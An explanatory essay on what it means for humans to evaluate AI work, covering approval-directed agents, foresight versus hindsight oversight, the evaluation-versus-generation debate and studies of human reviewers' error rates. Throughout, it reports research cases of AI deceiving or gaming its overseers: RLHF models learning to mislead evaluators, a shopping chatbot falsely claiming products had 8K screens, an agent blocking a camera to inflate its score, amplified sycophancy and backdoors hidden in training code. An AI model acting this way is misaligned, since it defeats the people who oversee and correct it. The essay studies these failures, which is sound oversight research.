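# What counts as human-evaluable: judgment by one person, by experts, by institutions and with AI help

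## What does it mean to say that humans can evaluate an AI's work?

Evaluating an AI system's work means judging whether it is good enough to use, such as whether a program does its job or a plan is safe to carry out. Most methods of training and controlling AI rely at some point on a person making that judgment. People are more likely to miss something as the work gets harder, so some researchers have proposed limiting AI to work that humans can evaluate. How much AI could do under that limit depends on what "humans can evaluate" means. The phrase can cover anything from a stranger looking at an answer for three minutes to a medical trial that runs for years.

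### The approval-directed agent

In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an early proposal for using human judgment to direct an AI. *Approval directed agents*, the text of the proposal on Arbital, describes a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each decision, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh is the overseer, the person or body that decides whether to accept an AI's work.

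An agent with the goal of winning at chess should play moves that win, whereas Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think are good. Because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, Christiano puts the quality of Arthur's decisions at "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". This limit raises the question of how far Arthur can surpass Hugh, and why Hugh would want such an agent.

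Christiano answers that the Hugh in the rule is mostly hypothetical. Arthur predicts ratings that Hugh rarely has to give, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. Christiano raises the limit by changing who Hugh is or what he looks at. The hypothetical Hugh can have powerful computers, many assistants, the benefit of hindsight and more time to think than any real decision would be worth. He can also rate smaller pieces of work, such as each choice about which lines of a chess game to explore, and a system built from billions of well-judged small choices could be much smarter than he is.

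A human-evaluable ceiling is a deliberate limit that keeps AI to work humans can evaluate. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a "spotlight" on the strategies that human experts can understand, within a much larger space of strategies that an AI might find. Researchers on scalable oversight try to widen the spotlight with methods that let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge alone. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, instead keeps the AI inside the spotlight. It rewards each step for how useful the overseer expects it to be, never for how things turned out. As a result, the AI will also miss excellent strategies that human experts can't understand.

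Others doubt that such a limit could last. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that avoiding deference to AIs becomes uncompetitive as they grow more capable. Whether the limit is worth its drawbacks depends on how much useful work AIs can do within it, and nobody can estimate that without first specifying who judges the work and how.

### Five things to fix

An AI's work is human-evaluable if a human evaluator can tell good work from bad with a tolerable error rate. A complete claim that work is human-evaluable specifies who judges, what time and tools they have, what question they answer, how much error is tolerable, and whether they judge before or after the work has consequences.

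Different people see different faults in an AI's work, so it matters who judges it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital tool that flags bleeding in head scans. A radiologist can correct the tool's report on one patient, while a safety officer who follows its results over weeks can notice its accuracy drifting, which no single scan would reveal.

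Whether people can evaluate an answer can depend as much on their time as on their skill. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and they could see a language model's argument for one of them. They were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, not much better than guessing, even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Groups of three to five people, reading without a time limit, had established the correct answers to the same questions.

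An evaluator can easily answer the wrong question without noticing, because whether work is correct, whether it is safe and whether it is better than the alternative can have three different answers. In Christiano's example on Arbital, an AI called Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh, the human who rates Arthur's actions, knows for sure whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across, so it drives. Hugh's ratings identify the best action, but they should have reflected whether the risk was acceptable. Christiano suggests that Hugh give a very bad rating to driving onto a bridge that falls and a small penalty to needless caution.

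An overseer can make two kinds of error, approving bad work (false acceptance) and rejecting good work. The overseer can usually reduce one by allowing more of the other, and the right balance depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, gives the best cut-off as the number of good items per bad one, multiplied by the stakes of judging a good item correctly relative to a bad one. With nine good items for every bad one and equal stakes, the overseer should reject only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to come from bad work as from good. If mistakes about bad work matter nine times as much, that factor drops to one. Human evaluation has no single tolerable error rate, because the stakes differ between uses such as a spam filter and a drug trial.

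### Before or after the consequences

Foresight evaluation means judging work before anyone knows its consequences, and hindsight evaluation means judging it afterwards. Researchers disagree about which is the safer basis for training AI.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model simulating the customer. Some chatbots learned from ratings given as soon as the conversation ended, and others from hindsight ratings, given after the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their true utility, which depended on whether the product met their need and on its price, fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two products had one, when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together, and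 a study with human participants also favoured hindsight ratings.

Farquhar and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. An agent rewarded for outcomes has an incentive to tamper with whatever reports them. In one of their toy environments, an agent under ordinary training learned to block a camera so that it could score twice where it should have scored once. They prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without looking at its results. They describe a scale that runs from pure prediction, through various uses of simulators, to carrying out the whole plan in the real world. At that far end, their method, MONA, becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and loses its benefit.

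The two results conflict less than the recommendations do. Evaluators go wrong with foresight when the AI can influence their forecast, and with hindsight when it can influence the evidence. Liang and colleagues drew their outcomes from a simulation that the chatbot's sales talk could not affect, a protection evaluators can't usually count on. For irreversible actions, there is little choice but to use foresight, because hindsight comes too late to stop them.

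### Evaluating, understanding and producing

Someone can evaluate a result without understanding it, and can understand a result they could not have produced. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now famous as Move 37, against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Nobody had to understand the move to know that AlphaGo had won, because the rules of Go determine the winner.

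Most work has no such rules, so when people evaluate it without understanding it, their judgment is only as good as the test they use instead. Wen and colleagues also had computer science and engineering students judge programs. The students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. After training that rewarded passing simple tests, the model wrote programs that were harder to read. The students fell back on their own tests, typically three to five per program, and wrong programs passed them all.

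Being able to evaluate work is also different from being able to produce it. On Farquhar and colleagues' scale, the most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. They think this is too strict for most purposes, because a person can often judge a plan they could not have devised or carried out. How often people can do this is a large, separate question.

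### What people could judge, and what they do

People also don't always judge in ordinary use what they could judge if they tried. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence of this from Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software and asks the user's permission for individual commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, but this alone proves little because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

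The exact figure deserves some caution, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and Anthropic was making a case for replacing their judgment with an automatic check. But a tester who stopped to read the command should have recognised the danger. The command was therefore human-evaluable, though about six in seven testers did not evaluate it. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people look harder at rarer, bigger requests, although disagreeing with a plan is easier than spotting a danger.

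Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer needs both the understanding to reach a judgment and the power to act on it. They warn that without both, oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so. A claim that humans can evaluate some kind of work should therefore come with a measurement of real people under working conditions, because otherwise it describes only a hypothetical evaluator like Christiano's Hugh.

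### Four standards

Four kinds of evaluator cover most of what people mean.

Under the individual standard, one person judges the work unaided. Examples include the readers who had three minutes and a passage, and anyone who asks a chatbot a question and decides whether to believe the reply.

Under the expert standard, several specialists look carefully at one piece of work, and someone combines their verdicts by vote, average or discussion. This standard covers what the specialists can settle using their field's knowledge.

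Under the institutional standard, institutions determine whether an AI's work is good through trials, replication, publication and use over months or years. No single participant has to be able to judge all of the work, and much of the evidence comes after the fact.

The assisted standard lets people judge with help from AI systems or checking software. Christiano sketched a version in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*. A human, Hugh, rates actions proposed by an AI, Arthur, and can consult Arthur while doing so. Hugh also oversees the help Arthur gives him. As Arthur improves, the two together become better at rating Arthur's actions.

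An organisation can use several of these standards at once. The hospital in Gaube and colleagues' example might have a radiologist who corrects individual reports, a designer who watches for drift and a compliance officer who can order the tool's retraining. The standards have no fixed ranking from weakest to strongest. A trial may settle a question that a panel of experts could not, but it is no use to somebody who must approve a command before it runs.

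Assistance does not always help people catch an AI's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of assistance, based on the model's top two answers, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right. On the 76 questions the model had got wrong, where a human check could have corrected it, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

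### What an error rate does to the accepted work

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. The overseer catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Then 20 bad outputs and 855 good ones get through, so 2.3% of the accepted outputs are bad. In general, if b is the share of outputs that are bad, h the share of bad outputs caught and f the share of good outputs rejected, the bad share of the accepted outputs is b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

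| Case | Bad outputs per 1,000 | Catch rate | Good outputs rejected | Bad share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80% | 5% | 2.3% |
| Worse AI, same overseer | 500 | 80% | 5% | 17.4% |
| Same AI, catch rate halved | 100 | 40% | 5% | 6.6% |
| Rates measured in EduPanel | 100 | 44% | 10% | 6.5% |

The overseers in the first two rows are equally good, but a much larger share of the outputs the second one approves are bad, because half of the outputs it reviews are bad. The last row uses rates measured in *EduPanel* (2026), where experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They objected to 10% of the correct outputs and caught 44% of the planted errors, so an 80% catch rate is generous by comparison.

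The halved catch rate represents selection against the evaluator, meaning training or search that favours whatever wins approval, including errors the evaluator misses. This selection can lower the catch rate without making the overseer careless. The overseer still rejects as much good work as before, but the bad work now looks more like the good. As a result, d′, the usual measure of discrimination, falls from about 2.5 to 1.4. It is the gap between the catch rate and the wrong-rejection rate, with both converted to standard deviations of a normal curve.

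Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this kind of selection makes a flaw more common. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the result applies to any flaw. In the simplest form of search, a model drafts N answers and a scoring system trained on human preferences picks the highest-scoring one. The rate of the flaw then changes by N times the covariance between having the flaw and U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. So if flawed answers are over-represented among the top scores, picking from more drafts makes them more common. Training against the same scores has a similar effect. Both methods amplify a bias that is already in the ratings.

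Wen and colleagues measured the effect on people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score highly with a second model trained to imitate human raters. For programming, they used two simple tests in place of the raters. Training barely improved the correctness of the model's answers, but the share of wrong answers that human judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering set-up, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The fall from 80% to 40% in the table is proportionally slightly steeper than any of these changes. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

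The share of errors an evaluator catches can change even when nobody trains a system against that evaluator. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested whether untrained people could spot false matches made by commercial face recognition software. The reviewers removed a significant share of the errors. At stricter settings the software made fewer false matches, but those that remained were harder for people to spot. Detection also varied between algorithms of comparable accuracy. An evaluator's error rate therefore depends on the system being evaluated as well as on the evaluator, and it needs to be measured again for each new model.

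## When can one person check work they could not have produced?

Most users of AI rely on the individual standard, because one person's unaided judgment is quick and costs almost nothing. But this standard works for an AI more capable than its overseer only if people can check work they could not have done themselves. Many researchers believe that people usually can, and summarize this idea with the slogan "evaluation is easier than generation."

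### The case that checking is easier

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, defended the slogan that evaluation is easier than generation with several examples in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). A sport is worth watching only if most of the audience can tell who is ahead and playing well is so hard that the best players stand out. Shoppers can compare smartphones, even on vague qualities such as how nice each is to hold, though hardly any of them could build one. Employers spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. If those short assessments were worthless, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that skipped assessments would outperform those that did them carefully.

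Paul Christiano, who proposed the approval-directed agent, argues from everyday experience that checking work is often easier than producing it. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. People can also tell that a program is useful to them more easily than they could write it. He thinks these experiences are relevant to AI because they occur wherever people want to delegate work.

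Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write, while its peer review takes 12 hours, with four reviews of three hours each. Yet he reports that when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for papers rated good enough for a talk.

Much of the 77% agreement could be chance, because NeurIPS rejects most submissions. If it accepts a quarter of them, two committees that each picked a quarter at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. The real committees got about 39% of the way from there to perfect agreement. That is better than chance, but two committees can also agree because they share a blind spot. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

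He also admits exceptions. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

### Problems with quick checks

In computer science, the answer to a problem can be much easier to check than to find. Take the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79 and 92, and ask whether some of them add up to 197. Finding the answer may require trying many of the 256 possible selections, but checking that 23, 37, 58 and 79 work takes only three additions. With 60 numbers there are more than a billion billion selections, but checking one never takes more than 59 additions.

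This problem belongs to a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there must be a checking procedure V such that the answer to a question x is yes if and only if V accepts x together with some certificate c. The length of c and the running time of V may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. In the example, c is the list of chosen numbers.

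The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in polynomial time, and the class P contains those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve, though nobody has proved it. For factoring, the gap seems wide in practice. Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

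However, problems in NP are guaranteed a quick check only when the answer is "yes". Nobody knows a kind of certificate that would always let someone quickly check a claim that no selection from 60 numbers adds up to the target, and most specialists doubt that one exists. Much of what people want to know about an AI's work is also negative, for example that a program has no security hole, an essay copies from nobody, or a plan has no hidden cost.

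### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the complexity class NP gives much less support than people suppose to the slogan that checking is easier than solving. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So even if P and NP differ, that shows only that checking can be easier than solving for problems of that kind.

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one takes seconds, since it can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure for checking whether a program halts gives the right answer for every program.

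One reader replied that Wentworth's example compares two different tasks. For any fixed yes-or-no question, checking can't be harder than solving, because a checker can always ignore the proposed proof and solve the problem from scratch. Wentworth's generator has an easier task than solving such a question, since it needs to produce only one program that halts, while his checker must handle every program anyone could write.

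Christiano's more practical reply was that an overseer can insist on work that is easy to judge, and so doesn't have to judge every possible piece of work. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, he would need very precise instruments to check it, but he can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, he can send back any program that does not obviously halt.

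Wentworth answered that this fails when somebody is trying to fool the overseer, because the work will then look easy to judge but still be bad. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing an error were punishable by death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if making an error were punishable by death, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching a fraud is enough for delegation.

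Christiano and Wentworth came closest to a testable disagreement when they discussed software. Both accept that it is harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. Christiano says this is because an attacker can hide one flaw in one place, while the defender has to search everywhere. But he says that once somebody points out a security flaw, confirming it is usually easy. He had looked at entries to a contest for C programs with concealed malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly after an explanation. Wentworth objected that people would mostly not notice the cases where they fail, so a shortage of known examples proves little. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, in areas where someone can settle whether a flaw is real by carrying out the attack.

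Another reader pointed out that confirming flaws one at a time does not establish that none remain. Christiano's answer therefore depends on having something to find the flaws, such as another AI, and a person working alone has no such help.

Leike concedes much of this. He notes that someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and that a reviewer who has never heard of the trick would miss it in the training code. He also leaves open whether reviewing code is still easier than writing it when the reviewer doesn't dare run it. He thinks rewriting potentially malicious code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

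### Faults that buyers do not notice

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth moves the dispute from programs to household goods, such as his keyboard, desk, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He didn't notice these faults when he bought the goods, so the manufacturers had no reason to spend money on fixing them.

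One of his cases is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. Blowing hot air out of the room draws warm air in from outside, but a buyer standing in front of the cool outlet won't feel it. Another is office furniture. People adjust their posture to a badly placed screen without thinking, and when their neck hurts hours later they have to work out why.

Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, replied that the main thing about a chair is that one can sit on it, which is easy to check. He can also tell that his pepper grinder grinds pepper, though he couldn't make one. Wentworth agreed that every product has some properties that are easy to check, and said that it is usually easy to get other people to supply those. But he objected that these properties rarely include everything that matters to the buyer.

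Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim, because verification can be easier than generation and still be hard. Shah doesn't care much if his refrigerator has faults he failed to notice, unless it would have been easier to build a better one from scratch. Another reader added that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he had not appreciated.

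Shah's distinction also applies to a human-evaluable ceiling, but there it weakens the optimists' case. To decide whether to buy a refrigerator or build one, a person only needs to know whether they are better at inspecting refrigerators than at building them. Someone deciding whether to release an AI's work needs to know how many serious faults they will miss, and there could still be many even if they are better at inspecting such work than at producing it. Leike gives the example of dietary supplements. Buyers can't measure what is in the pills without expensive laboratory equipment, so they take them and see how they feel. Where regulation is weak, low-quality products often flood such markets, and some supplements contain unhealthy contaminants.

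### Rejecting the bad and recognising the good

A reviewer with limited judgment might still be good enough if she errs towards rejecting good work rather than accepting bad work. In a discussion of his essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike considered it much more important to reject all bad proposals than to recognise every good one. If a reviewer turns down good work, the AI can produce more, which takes only more computing power.

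Suppose that 1 in 100 of an AI's proposals is good and that the reviewer recognises only a tenth of the good ones. If she never accepts a bad proposal, the AI will need to make about 1,000 proposals to get one accepted, but that one will be good. If she accepts just 1% of the bad proposals, she will accept about one good proposal and ten bad ones out of the same 1,000. Using more computing power to generate more proposals increases both numbers in the same proportion, so it doesn't make an accepted proposal more likely to be good.

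Leike thought unaided people probably could not reject every bad proposal, though he did not rule this out for proposals from the first AI systems able to do useful research.

Wentworth objected in the same discussion that if an AI searches for proposals that look promising to a reviewer, the search also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. Of all possible ten-page documents that would look good to a human evaluator, he argued, only a very small fraction would also be good, because each further complicated requirement shrinks the set exponentially. Another participant illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2^200 texts would persuade a reviewer and 2^100 of them are correct, a persuasive text chosen at random has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct.

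Christiano objected that this argument would apply equally to people who write proposals, and people do sometimes write good ones. He prefers to imagine delegating to a capable but unscrupulous person. He expects such a person to find it easier to fool the reviewer when the review is short, but thinks good work soon becomes the easier way to pass when the review is long and informed critics are looking for flaws. Wentworth replied that human authors can observe their own reasoning and learn to trust it, whereas an AI may reason very differently from the explanation it gives.

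The counting argument is weak by itself, because nobody writes by picking at random among persuasive texts. The direction in which training pushes an AI's drafts matters more. Wen and colleagues' experiments support Wentworth on this point, but their evaluators had only minutes, so the results don't test Christiano's expectations about long reviews.

### Work that takes longer to check than to propose

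Some work is slow to check even when nobody is trying to deceive. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), compares how long tasks take to do and to check. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking somebody else's data-processing program takes about as long as writing it. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years.

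Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the check tracks real quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. This is a rule of thumb rather than a strict law, and its main support is that AI has beaten most benchmarks that researchers have proposed. But as Wei notes, benchmarks without the first four properties have trouble becoming popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks that could show whether AI does worse on them.

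If he is right, AI will improve fastest at tasks that people can check quickly. But a single reader's quick verdict usually lacks the fourth property. An AI trained on such verdicts will become good at getting favorable ones.

People can make some work easier to check by preparing in advance. Jason Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and thorough tests for a programming problem. This preparation can take more effort than the work itself. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his cryptography software, made this point about AES, a widely used encryption standard, in reply to Christiano, who had said that recognising a good cipher is obviously easier than inventing one. Dai guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that researchers had put into learning what makes a cipher secure, including finding the attacks it must withstand. He added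 that nobody yet knows how to prove that AES is secure. Someone who checks a piece of work quickly is often relying on years of other people's research, which doesn't exist yet in a new field.

### When the agent knows more than the overseer

Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why an overseer who is cleverer than an AI may still be unable to check everything it does. An agent A produces some work y, and an overseer B rewards it with B(y), B's estimate of the work's true value U(y). A will do what B wants if B's estimate is as good as any that A could make. But A may have thought of something while producing y that B never considers, however clever B is. A can then choose work that B rates highly but that A has reason to think is bad.

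William Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* uses an example of Christiano's in which an agent with access to a library must write an original critical analysis without plagiarising. If the agent takes its argument from an obscure book, the overseer can't detect the copying from the analysis alone and would have to find the book, even if the overseer is the better critic.

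Arbital describes a similar case. The agent solves a Sudoku-like puzzle and hands over only some of the numbers. The overseer can find solutions too, but most of them don't match the agent's numbers, so she can't tell whether those numbers belong to any full solution. Here the agent can easily clear up the doubt by showing her the rest of the grid.

An overseer may want a picture of a cat with no secret message hidden in it. Someone can prove that a picture is bad by revealing a hidden message, but there is no short way to prove that it is clean. Plagiarism works the same way. A reader can confirm it in a minute by comparing a copied passage with its source, but has no comparably quick way to confirm that a text is original.

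The overseer can reject any work whose rationale she doesn't understand. This protects her from clever plans she can't follow, but it also rules out the good ones. It doesn't help with the cat picture, which she believes she understands perfectly. She could instead ask whether she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself, but in that case she would know why it was supposed to work, and she doesn't know that now.

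She could also read the agent's thoughts, but Arbital notes that she would need to understand something about how the agent's mind works. Informed oversight then becomes a problem of interpreting AI systems, which a person can't do without tools.

### How well unaided people do

It is difficult to measure how well people judge work on the hardest real tasks, because those tasks have no answer key. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) recommends planting errors. Researchers take a real request and answer, make a second version of the answer with a flaw in it, and show each evaluator one version at random to see whether they find the flaw. An audience member warned that evaluators might learn to spot the tampering instead of the mistake. Leike also acknowledged that flaws planted by people tend to be easy to find, so these tests may overstate how often evaluators catch real errors.

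Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiments are still the clearest demonstration that training can make an AI's errors harder for people to see, but the models used are now several generations old. Later studies looked at people with more time or expertise.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers were selective, accepting fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. But they believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, when the tasks with AI had taken them 19% longer. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is now a matter of history. The programmers' misjudgment is more informative, because it concerned their own work in projects where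 they were the experts.

Research ideas are harder to judge than code because they can't be run. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by either an expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on one idea and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects. Compared with the scores the ideas had received as proposals, the AI's ideas dropped significantly more than the human ideas on novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality.

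People who judge ordinary factual answers also respond to the wrong signals. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

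In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), unaided people scored low on the questions that the model had got wrong. This supports the same conclusion, though those questions were probably harder than average. Oversight matters most on the questions that the AI gets wrong, and an overseer's high accuracy on the rest does not make up for failure on those.

These studies show that confident readers with a few minutes to check a fluent answer are poor at detecting the errors that remain in it. They don't show that people are bad at judging AI work in general. The programmers rejected more than half of what the AI offered them, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators still rejected some wrong answers after training.

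### When a person's intuition deserves trust

People often judge work by whether it feels right, and sometimes this is justified. Daniel Kahneman, who researched errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced firefighters make decisions, had expected to disagree about when such feelings are reliable, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they largely agreed. They concluded that the situation must contain regular cues to what is going on, and that the person must have had a real opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

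Experienced nurses can sense that a premature baby is developing an infection because there are reliable cues and the nurses have had the chance to learn them. The cues that stock pickers and long-range political forecasters would need are too weak or don't exist. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is sound, since people can feel sure of a judgment they never had a chance to learn how to make. The same professional can have sound intuitions about one part of the job and unreliable ones about another.

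People who review AI work often meet neither condition. Editors and senior programmers learned their cues from human work, in which clumsy writing or untidy code often goes with careless thinking. AI systems can write fluently when they are wrong, so that cue loses its value. New models also arrive every few months and make different mistakes. Feedback is scarce, because a reviewer who accepts a subtle error may never hear about it. Reviewers can get more feedback by rechecking work they have accepted, or by practising on work with planted errors that are revealed afterwards.

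### What one person can and cannot judge

One person can judge work when the result alone shows whether it succeeded, as with a game of chess, a Sudoku solution, a factorisation or a sum that must come to a known total. One person can also judge matters of their own taste. Somebody who asks for a poem for a friend or a new layout for their kitchen can decide as well as anyone whether they like it.

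The individual standard also covers work whose faults will show up soon and do little harm. A failed recipe ruins one dinner. A reader who knows a report well can spot and correct most errors in a summary of it. Christiano's view is persuasive here, because a reviewer who catches many of the faults and can send the work back does better than someone who insists on doing everything alone.

A layperson can check some things about software but not others. Wei points out that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working, though a team of engineers needs years to build one. The same layperson can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely. Wentworth describes a similar difficulty in hiring a contractor to write part of an app. Software can verify whether code meets a precise description of what it should do, but he finds that writing the description takes at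 least as much work as writing the code.

Sometimes people can't say precisely what they want. Wentworth can't write a test for whether a particular refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough. Another reader observed that nobody has stated the problem in a form a computer could work on, so the difficulty has nothing to do with computing power or NP. Similarly, when an AI recommends a career or a city to live in, the advice may sound convincing, but the user can only check it by living with the choice.

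Waiting for the outcome does not always help one person judge the work either. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 people who make it do their part correctly. If it fails, the person who built one connector can't tell whether the connector caused the failure. Finding out would be a large and expensive project. An AI that contributed one part of a large project would be equally hard for one person to assess.

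Some scientific claims cannot be checked just by reading the paper. Wentworth describes reading one that reports which protein controls inflammation after a kind of skull surgery. A careful reader can look for signs of bad statistics or clumsily invented data. But the paper does not contain enough information to show whether the result is true, however clever the reader is, so somebody has to repeat the experiment to find out.

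## How much more can a panel of experts judge?

Under the expert standard, a panel can judge better than its members can individually, in two ways. Its members know different things, so together they can notice faults that none of them would find alone. And if they make unrelated mistakes, combining their verdicts cancels out many of them.

These two benefits call for different ways of combining verdicts. Suppose an AI designs a drug trial and five experts review the plan. Only the pharmacologist knows that the dose is dangerous for people with kidney disease. If the panel votes, it approves the plan four to one. To use her knowledge, the panel must either listen to her reasons or let one serious objection stop the plan. Voting works better when the members know roughly the same things and each sometimes makes mistakes.

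### What different reviewers notice

Reviewers of the same work often notice different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into separate criticisms. Only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms matched a criticism in another's review. Scientists from the same fields judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best reviewer correct, and 79% of those from its worst.

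Experiments with planted errors show how many errors individual reviewers miss. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of them. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, three papers each, with nine major errors in every paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper and, after some reviewers had been trained, 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two. The training had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

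If each reviewer has an independent chance h of finding each error, n reviewers together find a share 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. The *BMJ* reviewers found an average of 29% of the errors in the first paper, so three of them would find about 64%, or nearly six of the nine. But this assumes that all the errors are equally easy to find. If three errors were obvious to most reviewers and the other six were invisible to all of them, the average reviewer could still find 2.58, but a panel of any size would find at most three. A panel of three would probably find between three and six, because some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, and tended to miss errors about the study's context. An editor can help a panel find more errors by choosing reviewers whose specialities cover each other's gaps.

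Reviewers sometimes object to good work, so a panel that acts on every objection will reject some of it. The experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos objected to 10% of the correct ones. If any member of a panel could veto, and each independently objected to 10% of good work, a panel of three would reject 27% of good work and a panel of eleven would reject 69%.

### Averaging out mistakes

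The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgment. In his jury theorem, an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each person is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

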